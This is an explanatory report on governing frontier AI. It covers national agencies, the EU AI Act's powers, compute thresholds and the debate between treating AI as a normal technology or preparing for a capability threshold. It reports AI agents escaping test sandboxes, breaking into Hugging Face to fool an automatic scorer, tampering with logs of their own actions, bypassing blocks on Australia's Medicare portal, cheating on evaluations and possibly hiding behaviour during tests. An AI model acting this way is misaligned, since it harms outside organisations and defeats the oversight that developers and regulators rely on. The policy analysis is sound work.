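# Regulating advanced AI beyond a national agency, and how more capable systems would change the task

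## What can a national AI agency do, and where does its reach end?

A national AI agency is a public body with legal power to license, test or inspect AI developers within one country. Many proposals for regulating advanced AI start from such a body because governments already run similar ones for medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants. These proposals mainly target frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Only a handful of companies build them. The European Commission is the closest thing to a working agency. In August 2026 it gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models and demand access to those models. Other designs range from private regulators to a treaty, and the case for them rests largely on the limits of a national agency's reach.

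### How developers make a frontier model

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they run a large neural network over an enormous collection of text and code. The network repeatedly predicts the next fragment, and the training program slightly adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers its behaviour depends on, to make the right answer more likely. This takes months and a large share of a company's chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, at 2 × 10^25, which is ten thousand times the figure for GPT-2.

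The next stage of training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program or solving a mathematics problem. An automatic checker or another model scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In many of these tasks, the model now acts as an agent, operating software over many steps. Developers also test agents for dangerous skills such as hacking. If the test environment is not fully isolated, the agent can end up acting on other people's computers.

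The next stage is internal deployment, when the developer uses the model inside the company, before or without releasing it publicly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that AI models already produce most of the code at major AI companies. The last stage is release, when the developer sells access through an app or a programming interface, or publishes the weights for anyone to download. A regulator can order a company to switch off a service, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have already copied.

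A regulator can act at several of these points. In Belfield's scheme, a developer would notify the government of a planned run before pretraining. Later it might have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument like those nuclear operators write, and eventually wait for approval, as companies do before a rocket launch. During training, the regulator could set security standards against theft of the weights and audit large data centres for undeclared runs. At release, it could require independent tests and hold the model back until the developer added safeguards or retrained it.

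The scheme depends on frontier training needing scarce chips and very large, visible buildings. Belfield concedes that his proposals lose much of their appeal if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, remove that need. The sequence is also poorly suited to internal deployment, because a developer's staff may have been using a model for months before it reaches the release gate.

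### The licensing proposal of 2023

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May 2023. He asked Congress to create an agency that would license work on AI models above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence of a company that broke safety standards. He also asked for tests for particular dangers, including whether a model could copy itself out of its developer's control, and for audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

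The same month, Altman, the best-known advocate of a national licence, also proposed international oversight. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*, he and his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect systems, require audits and set security levels for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Models below a significant capability threshold would be exempt from such rules.

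Drug and aviation regulators are the usual analogies. The US Food and Drug Administration keeps a medicine off the market until its maker has shown evidence from trials. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft design before airlines may fly it, and it can ground the fleet afterwards. Amodei took aviation as his pattern in June 2026: frontier models should go through technical testing and auditing, and government should block or reverse the release of those that fail. (He runs a company that such an agency would regulate, and Anthropic published its own legislative proposal alongside the essay.)

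Drug and aviation regulators also control testing. A company needs clearance before it gives an unapproved drug to volunteers and permission before it flies an experimental aircraft.

An agency of this kind would have some mix of six powers. The European Union is a bloc of countries, but within its single market the Commission now does much of what a national agency would do, and the table lists its powers alongside those of the general model.

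| Power | What an agency could do | What the European Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Make developers declare large training runs or models | Require notice of models above a compute threshold |
| Licensing | Forbid training or release without prior permission | No general licence; it can block a model in urgent cases |
| Testing | Evaluate a model for dangerous capabilities | Run evaluations itself or appoint outside experts |
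| Inspection | Examine records, code and facilities | Demand documents, source code and weights |
| Recall | Take a model off the market | Request restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Fines | Punish breaches and refusals | Charge up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### The European Commission as a working case

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties.

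Officials can begin an investigation by demanding a developer's technical documentation and any other information they need to judge compliance, under *Article 91* in the European Commission's published text of the Act. To inspect the model itself, they can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, including the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, grants this power. It also lets them require the developer to switch off logging that would record what they did, which is sensible because a developer that could watch the tests could learn to pass them.

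Under the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, officials may request safeguards if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models). The article also lets them request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Providers can be fined for failing to comply with these requests or for refusing access to the model, according to *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed sum matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. A company with turnover of €20 billion would face a fine of at most €600 million.

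The Commission can also act before it opens formal proceedings. The European Commission regulation lets it issue an interim order keeping a model off the market if it finds an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage. This resembles refusing a licence, except that officials have to justify stopping the model instead of the developer having to justify releasing it.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with an additional set for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 14 October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told an audience in Dublin that the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

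She named no companies, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that day that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays from Euronews, without independent confirmation, that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient.

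Self-reporting has a worse record. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), OpenAI failed to file the incident report that the Act required after its models got out of a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a repository of software packages.

The United States had no federal licence for frontier models as of October 2026. A June executive order moved only "incrementally" towards a greater government role, in Amodei's words, and the White House Accord that six technology companies signed in September is voluntary. Amodei describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report critical incidents.

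### Four limits on its reach

Article 2 of the AI Act, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, covers companies that place general-purpose models on the Union market, wherever they are based. The EU can therefore threaten a Californian developer with fines and lost European sales, but a developer that gives up those sales can keep running its model in California. An American agency would have more power over American developers but little over Chinese ones. Belfield's domestic regime has the same territorial limit, since it can at most assure a government about training runs inside its own borders.

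Expertise is scarce too. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen replied to a member of the European Parliament that the office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, the majority with technical backgrounds. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that would use the new powers has 36 people. By either count, the team is small compared with developers that employ thousands.

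The Commission can draw on outside expertise. Its scientific panel met on 9 October to discuss loss of control and recursive self-improvement (AI systems building more capable successors), according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and it must then consider any contracts they have held with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The rule makes sense, but it probably leaves fewer experts to choose from, because many of the people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for a company that makes one.

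Rule-making is slow, as the EU's AI Act illustrates. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Legislators adopted it in June 2024, and the power to fine model developers took effect more than two years later. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment software, to December 2027 and, for AI in products such as medical devices, to August 2028. Legal 500 attributes the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities.

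Amodei complains that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI can go from "an amusing toy" to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The second phrase is his description of powerful AI, which he thinks is likely if present trends last another year or two. Yet he defends part of the delay, arguing that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and that early rules might have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the real risks. An agency could not solve that problem by hiring more lawyers, because detailed rules written early may be badly aimed, and if it waits for evidence, developers may have moved on to a different kind of system.

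The most important limit for more capable AI is that the AI Act's rules are triggered by a model's release, but the summer's break-ins happened during tests. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the Act to Soares as "product legislation", built around the moment when a company places something on the market. *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024) quotes the Act's recital 97, which excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market.

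The Commission has given two answers on this point that are hard to reconcile. It told Soares that a developer's duty to assess and reduce systemic risk lasts from the start of the large pretraining run until the model is retired. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* described the Act's reach more narrowly, saying that officials will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

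Perhaps both can be true. A developer that sells a model may have to show afterwards that it managed the risks from the first day of training, even though nobody in Brussels was supervising at the time. But on the official's reading, the agency has no authority over a model in testing until the accident happens. A developer that never sold a model and used it only to build the next one might not come under the Act at all.

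The remedies have the same gap, because withdrawing a model from the market has no effect on one that was not on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a company can also say it has shut down the offending model and moved to another. He wants regulators to spell out what they can require, which might include limits on internet access until the developer has fixed the safety problem. A legislature could go further and apply a rule from training or internal deployment, as Belfield's pre-training approval would. The rule would then no longer depend on a model's release, but it would not solve the problems of territory, expertise and speed.

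The other designs each address one or more of these gaps. Government would license private regulators to set detailed requirements for developers and check that they are met. Insurance and liability would make developers pay for the harm they cause, with courts and insurers pricing the risk. A pacing law would limit how fast capabilities grow so that safety work can keep up. States could create an international AI agency to set, check or enforce rules across borders. In a joint international project, governments would build the most capable systems together. A treaty prohibition would commit states not to build superintelligence.

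## What changes for governance when AI passes a higher capability threshold?

Governments could adopt any of these designs just to fix weaknesses in a national agency. But some people who build frontier models think the usual way of regulating products will stop working once AI passes a higher capability threshold, the level at which it could cause catastrophic harm or drive its own development.

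Altman and his colleagues at OpenAI took this position early. Their *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) called for international inspections but exempted weaker models, because the risks of the models of that time seemed to them comparable to those of other internet technologies. They wrote that "we can't just be reactive" about superintelligence, which might threaten humanity's existence.

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) divides opinion into two schools. One holds that AI is a "normal technology" like the printing press or the internet, so society will have time to adapt and the conventional tools of policy should work. The other expects superintelligence to develop and spread at a speed humanity has not seen before, in which case OpenAI would not expect typical regulation "to be able to do much either". It would then rely on close work with the executive branches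 of several countries, particularly on bioterrorism and self-improving AI. Until then, it wants almost all uses of today's technology to carry minimal extra burdens. (A high threshold suits the company, since it exempts nearly everything OpenAI sells.)

Amodei also places the change in the future, though perhaps the near future. He meant his June 2026 aviation model for "the current stage of the exponential". In the same essay, he wrote that the most powerful systems may later look less like aircraft and more like nuclear materials that someone could turn into weapons, and that governments might then need more aggressive measures. He did not specify these measures because he thought designing them now would be as premature as designing his current proposals would have been in 2024.

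These positions rest on six separate arguments, and it is possible to accept some of them and reject others.

### Harm before release

An AI agent can do damage while its developer is still testing it, whereas an aircraft can hardly injure the public before it flies. The developer may also run the agent with fewer restrictions than any customer would face. To find out how well a model can hack, for example, testers switch off the filters that would normally make it refuse.

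In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) expect outsiders to know less and less about what the best AI systems can do. They argue that developers are likely to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, and that the models they use internally will usually be more capable than those on sale. The gap in knowledge will widen further if those models also speed up the developers' research.

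Two incidents in the summer of 2026 tested the argument. The break-in at Hugging Face happened in July, while OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), about 700 agents took part. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased research prototype. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its data, not yet knowing that its own agents were responsible.

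In the other incident, in June, OpenAI researchers asked an internal agent to study public spending on medicine. The agent ran into blocks on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It got around the blocks and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI said the files included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

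The dates below come mainly from Forlini, Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

| Event | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break in | 8 to 13 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
| OpenAI finds that its agents did it | 20 July | By 12 August |
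| The victim finds out | Detects it unaided, announces it on 16 July | OpenAI's email arrives on 10 September, staff see it on 11 September |
| National authorities find out | By 21 July at the latest, from OpenAI's public statement | Cyber Security Centre on 15 September, Prime Minister's office about 19 September |
| The public learns of OpenAI's role | 21 July | 24 September |

It is unclear whether any American authority knew about the Hugging Face breach before the public did. OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Combs (2026) reported in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that the FBI declined to comment.

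OpenAI may have had no legal duty to tell anyone. KQED reads California's law as not requiring a report, while Arnold and Llerena think the answer is unclear. The laws in California, New York and Illinois share a definition of a "critical safety incident" with four categories, three of which require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert its controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena point out that officials would often need the report to know whether the law required one.

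California gives developers 15 days to report a qualifying incident after discovering it. OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face incident within a day, but it emailed Australia about the Medicare break-in 84 days after it happened. Up to 55 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, during a review of billions of past agent runs. For at least 29 days, OpenAI knew about the break-in and had not told Australia. California's deadline would not have helped the Australian government much, because the report would have gone to an emergency office in Sacramento.

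OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that its response "was not good enough". He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. No one knows how many similar incidents have happened at other developers, because incidents are counted only if a company searches its logs and chooses to publish the results.

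The harm in both cases was small. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact of the Medicare breach "relatively minor", as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported, and Kwon said the breach itself was not very sophisticated. The incidents show that an unreleased model can harm outsiders and that a government may learn of it only when the developer decides to tell it, but they are weak evidence about whether the next such accident would be catastrophic.

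### Rules that arrive late

One common measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks a system can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that AI systems doing software engineering had progressed within a few years from tasks that take a person a few seconds to tasks that take more than an hour, and that it expected them to handle tasks that take days or weeks soon.

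If the length of tasks that AI systems can handle doubles every *d* months, and a rule takes *T* months to go from draft to enforcement, then by the time the rule applies, systems can handle tasks 2^(*T*/*d*) times as long as when officials drafted it. With a delay of 24 months, a doubling time of 4 months means six doublings, or tasks 64 times as long. A doubling time of 7 months means about 3.4 doublings, or tasks about 11 times as long.

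Officials who wrote a rule for systems that could do one hour's work would therefore be supervising systems that could do 64 hours' work (eight working days) in the faster case, and about a day and a half's work in the slower case. Twenty-four months is a fair assumption, since the AI Act's fines for model developers took longer.

This calculation extrapolates a trend that could slow or stop. Task length is also a rough guide to danger. A system that can do eight days of routine programming unaided is not 64 times as dangerous as one that can do an hour of it, and it might be no better at designing a pathogen. The calculation still shows how much a faster procedure could help. Halving the delay to 12 months cuts the multiple from 64 to 8 if the doubling time is 4 months, and from about 11 to about 3 if it is 7 months.

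Legislators could shorten the delay by passing a short law and letting an agency set and update the details. Arnold and Llerena recommend a narrow power of this kind for incident reporting. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked for national rules that are "capability-based" and can evolve with the technology, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. A rule triggered by a specific dangerous capability does not go out of date merely because models improve, but someone has to be able to test for that capability.

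Flexible rules would also ease Amodei's worry that early rules may be badly aimed, which comes partly from Anthropic's experience with its voluntary safety framework. He writes that when the company gives itself a fixed list of requirements, the ones that turn out to matter very little can easily take up 95% of the effort. A statute would be much harder to rewrite than Anthropic's framework.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

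Regulation of ordinary products relies on learning from accidents. After an aircraft crashes, investigators work out why, the regulator grounds others of its type, and the manufacturer fixes the fault. People die in the crash, but air travel continues and becomes safer. This method fails if the first serious accident does more damage than society can recover from.

A terrorist might use an AI model to make a contagious pathogen, which no regulator could recall once it was spreading. An AI system might also copy itself to computers its developer does not control and resist attempts to remove it. Amodei thinks severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers in biology have a strong advantage over defenders and the worst case is worse.

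In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

That worry comes from someone who sees unreleased models, and he offers no calculation for it. Even if he is right, the world could probably recover from a loss of that size, as it has from financial crises that cost more. The argument depends on harms worse than his example, such as a pandemic or a system that people could never shut down. If such harms are possible, waiting for evidence of harm would be a mistake. But the argument is hard to check because its supporters cannot point to a past case.

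### Tests that tell less

Nearly every proposal for regulating frontier models depends on testing them. A developer might learn to pass the tests, and a more capable model might do so without the developer's help. If the model can distinguish a test from real use, it might behave well only during the test, and the result would then be little help in predicting how it will behave for customers.

There is already good evidence that models cheat. Arnold and Llerena cite a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, that models "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". One model that was supposed to update a web application instead produced a picture of a fake version.

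The Hugging Face agents did something similar on a larger scale. METR and Redwood Research, which studied the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI's request, told Forlini that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early accounts said they were after the test answers, but METR and Redwood found that they could already generate answers without solving the problems as intended. The agents also tampered with records of their own actions.

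These cases show models trying to raise their scores. A model that hid a dangerous ability, or behaved safely only while it recognised that it was being tested, would worry a regulator more, and neither case shows this. Still, if a system can forge the record of what it did, that record is unreliable evidence of its behaviour, whatever its purpose.

Testers also need to follow what a model is doing. Current models reason in text before they act, and OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts containing this reasoning. If future models reasoned in a form people could not read, an investigation like this one would have much less evidence.

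In July, however, the models' reasoning was readable, and OpenAI's monitoring still did not raise the alarm in time. The company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Better monitoring could have helped, and it would not require a new theory of governance.

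### Stolen weights and national rivalry

Anyone who steals a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it, and can remove the safeguards or retrain it for another purpose. A regulator cannot recall a stolen copy, just as it cannot recall a published one. As models become more useful for hacking or weapons research, foreign intelligence services have more reason to steal them.

Protecting a model's weights is closer to guarding military secrets than to certifying a product. Amodei wrote in June that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, showed AI models to be "tools of global and national strategic consequence". He would require developers to meet strong security standards, hire people to attack their own systems, and work with government against the most serious threats. A consumer-safety agency has little experience of such work and might have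 to share it with the security services.

States may also come to see the leading system as a strategic asset. Anthropic encouraged this view in a submission asking the US government to treat powerful AI as "a critical national asset" (Anthropic, 2025). Amodei later compared a country with powerful AI fighting one three years behind to Second World War Marines fighting medieval swordsmen. He wants democracies to share advanced chips with one another and deny them to their adversaries.

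If a government believes this, it has reason to shield the leading developer from delays, keep safety test results secret and turn foreign inspectors away. It might equally take tighter control of the developer. The Trump administration temporarily restricted OpenAI and Anthropic to stop American adversaries from misusing their technology, according to a *Washington Post* report relayed by the Czech site natoaktual.cz. This was a national security decision, and a product regulator with published standards and rights of appeal would have made it differently.

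How far this goes depends on how long a lead lasts. Amodei's comparison assumes a gap of three years. If rivals can match a frontier model within months, as his critics believe, the comparison to Marines fighting swordsmen holds only if AI-driven research can turn that short lead into an advantage worth years.

### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, developed the main alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that policy should reduce uncertainty and build resilience, and that drastic measures based on the assumption that superintelligence would be hard to control would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be normal. They still expect AI to become far more advanced than it is now and to transform the economy, but slowly enough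 for institutions to keep up.

*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, starts from the difference between what a system can do and what people use it for. A new capability has little economic effect until someone builds a product around it, organisations rearrange their work to use it, and regulators allow it in places such as hospitals. Each step takes time, and the slides give the timescale for AI's transformative effects as "over decades".

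This is a serious objection to the timing example. A 64-fold increase in task length describes AI's performance in a laboratory, and a bank may take years to hand a small part of that work to a machine. Banking rules would then have to keep pace with the bank's adoption of AI, which would happen at a speed regulators are used to.

Slow adoption also leaves people in control of how AI is used. *AI as Normal Technology* describes a world in which people and organisations hold most of the control, and controlling AI makes up a growing share of human work. A bank that installs an agent can decide which accounts it may access and which payments a person must approve, and can shut it off. On this view, safety depends a great deal on thousands of such decisions, and it is a mistake for a government to concentrate on the few companies that train models.

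Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can predict AI's effects well enough to prevent all harm in advance. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say this makes AI a more serious challenge for policymakers, because institutions will have to react quickly to things they did not foresee. They add that they should have been clearer in the original essay that resilience is a response to diffuse, gradual harms as well as possible catastrophes.

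#### Resilience or restriction

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's account of the labour market but thought that AI's dangers justified "extraordinary" government action, including limits on what companies may release. They answered him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, but conceded that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Slow diffusion therefore offers no protection against misuse. The risk of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on whether society has prepared.

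They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They think such measures are sometimes right but need a stronger justification. Testing before release is low on this scale, and they think it could usefully give defenders time to prepare. They also regard export controls on chips as a modest step.

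Kapoor and Narayanan object mainly to nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous capabilities in a few trusted hands, as governments have tried to do with nuclear weapons. Nuclear nonproliferation has required a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and at times military confrontation. It has been somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is very hard to get. But the techniques for building AI are widely known, and they estimate that publicly available capabilities trail the frontier by a few months at most.

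If they are right, a government that wanted to keep a capability scarce would have to restrict downloadable models, then access to commercial ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. It would have to start over with the next powerful digital technology. These restrictions would protect a single chokepoint, which one discovery that made training much cheaper could break.

Resilience means strengthening the systems that an attack would hit. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend defending against cyberattacks by using AI to find weaknesses in schools, hospitals and power grids, and by paying experts to report flaws. For biological attacks, they want companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, governments to track dangerous materials, and trusted experts to probe the defences for gaps. Most of these measures would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

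They support this with the history of computer security. Automated tools that find software flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone can download them. These tools have mainly helped defenders, who have better access to their own systems. The US government also tried to restrict strong encryption and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

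Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was rough, with a period when 15-year-olds could bring down major commercial websites, and they do not expect the AI transition to go smoothly by default either. The older tools are also an imperfect precedent, because they only listed flaws and a person decided what to do about them, whereas the agents in July attacked a company without waiting for such a decision.

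Both of the summer's incidents give some support to the case for resilience. Hugging Face's defences were good enough to detect and stop about 700 agents before the agents' developer knew what they were doing. The Medicare portal was an old system whose owner noticed nothing, and the agency checked its inbox for security warnings once a day. Australia's government services minister has since asked for the portal's data to move to a better-protected platform, which is an ordinary policy measure.

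Both cases, though, raise a problem for the idea of control at the point of use. The user was OpenAI, which understands its own models better than any bank or hospital could, and it failed to keep control of them. Kapoor and Narayanan could fairly reply that better containment and monitoring would have prevented this. But the developer would need a reason to pay for those measures, and resilience elsewhere in society does not obviously provide one.

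They also acknowledge that governments neglect resilience because it takes money, legislation and cooperation between many agencies, which the US federal government is not good at. Restricting a few AI companies is much easier, since the executive branch can sometimes do it alone. This somewhat weakens the practical case for their policy, as a government that cannot manage normal policymaking will not build resilience just because it would be the better choice.

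#### What the adoption data show

Thompson argued from the state of the American economy that AI had so far been slow to affect work. GDP growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. Kapoor and Narayanan cite these figures as common ground.

By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of computing a day to run AI agents, according to Fortune (2026). The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. Several teams had stopped holding sessions to help researchers with technical problems because agents now handled many of those problems.

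Yet even at OpenAI adoption was uneven. Researchers at the 90th percentile used upwards of $7,000 worth of computing a day, more than ten times the median, and most people used agents sparingly. If experts who work at the company that makes the agents are still learning how to use them, slow diffusion in hospitals and law firms is easy to believe. (Spending on computing is also a measure of effort. It does not show how much better or faster the research became.)

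The two sets of figures are compatible because they cover different places. National statistics show that AI has not yet transformed the economy, but they would look much the same if AI were rapidly taking over research at three or four companies, which employ too few people to affect the unemployment rate. For a regulator worried about recursive self-improvement, adoption inside those companies is what matters. The usual obstacles to adoption are weakest there, because a developer can use its own model without building a product, persuading a customer or waiting for a medical regulator.

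### Which arguments need a threshold?

The two sides disagree most about whether AI capability will jump at some point, but most arguments for changing governance do not depend on whether it does.

| Argument | Does it need a sharp threshold? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Harm before release | No | Developers running capable agents without adequate containment |
| Late rules | No | Capability growing faster than the law can change |
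| Less informative tests | No | Models getting better at cheating or harder to follow |
| Stolen weights | No | Weights becoming more valuable to a thief |
| Strategic rivalry | Only in its strong form | A lead large enough to decide a conflict |
| Irreversible mistakes | Largely | The first serious accident being too large to recover from |

Irreversible mistakes rank last because gradual change would probably bring warnings. If each generation of models were only a little more dangerous than the last, smaller accidents would tend to come before larger ones, and regulators could learn from them if developers reported them. If capability jumped sharply from one model to the next, the first serious accident might be catastrophic. Biology is a partial exception because even gradual progress could eventually put a pathogen within a terrorist's reach without a smaller outbreak first.

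States already compete over AI, as export controls show, and would keep doing so even if AI never passed a higher capability threshold. This rivalry would become a different problem if AI could give one country a decisive military advantage, because its rivals might then think they had to act first.

The arguments that hold if change is gradual are mostly arguments for a better national agency. It would need authority over internal deployment, the power to update its own rules, and a right to receive incident reports promptly. Someone would also have to set security standards for model weights. Kapoor and Narayanan would accept some of this. They list transparency and auditing among the points on which people already agree, whether or not they think AI is a normal technology.

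The risk of irreversible mistakes and of a decisive lead could justify stopping a developer before anyone has been hurt, or placing the most capable systems under international control. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that governments will acquire permanent powers over what people may build and publish because of a threshold that AI never reaches. Amodei fears that AI will reach it before legislation passes, so he wants governments to lay the foundations now and keep the stronger powers for later. That compromise works only if officials can recognise the threshold early enough to use those powers.

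## How would a regulator know that the threshold had been passed?

A legislature that wants to keep stronger powers in reserve must specify what will bring them into force. This trigger is useful only if it follows the danger closely, gives officials time to act, and depends on something outsiders can check. Lawmakers, developers and researchers have proposed five kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | What it measures | Main way it fails | Can an outsider check it? |
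|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used to train one model | Better algorithms reach the same capability with less | Roughly, from the number of chips and the length of the run |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Whether a model can do a specific harmful thing | A weak test misses the ability | Yes, with full access to the model |
| Perplexity | How well a model predicts text after pretraining | It misses gains from reinforcement learning | Only with the developer's help |
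| Automation of AI research | How much of the research AI does, or how much faster it goes | AI's share of the work can rise without faster progress | Hardly, without internal records |
| Size of the developer | Research spending or revenue | A small company may catch up cheaply | Yes, from audited accounts |

### Training compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for a frontier model ten times higher, at 10^26. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is between the two thresholds.

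Training compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can calculate it before a run begins. It equals the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can perform per second, the fraction of that capacity the run uses, and the length of the run in seconds. A cluster of 10,000 chips rated at 10^15 operations per second and running at 40% of capacity for 100 days would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. An inspector who knew the number of chips and the dates could make a similar estimate without seeing the model.

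A compute threshold can miss capable systems because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold improvement each year. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* every year, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need 10^26/*g*^*t* after *t* years. At threefold a year, it will need about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in two years, barely above the EU's threshold of 10^25. At sixfold, it will need about 2.8 × 10^24, well below that threshold.

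Anthropic has since shown that the problem is real. On 4 December 2026, co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and some with much less. They included models that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家. If Belfield's estimate for GPT-4 is right, those models used less than five times the compute of GPT-4, which dates from early 2023.

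This was not what Anthropic had expected. In a statement that Willison (2025) posted, the company said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. ("Most" does leave room for some 2026 models above the line, so the disclosure does not show that Anthropic escapes the state laws.)

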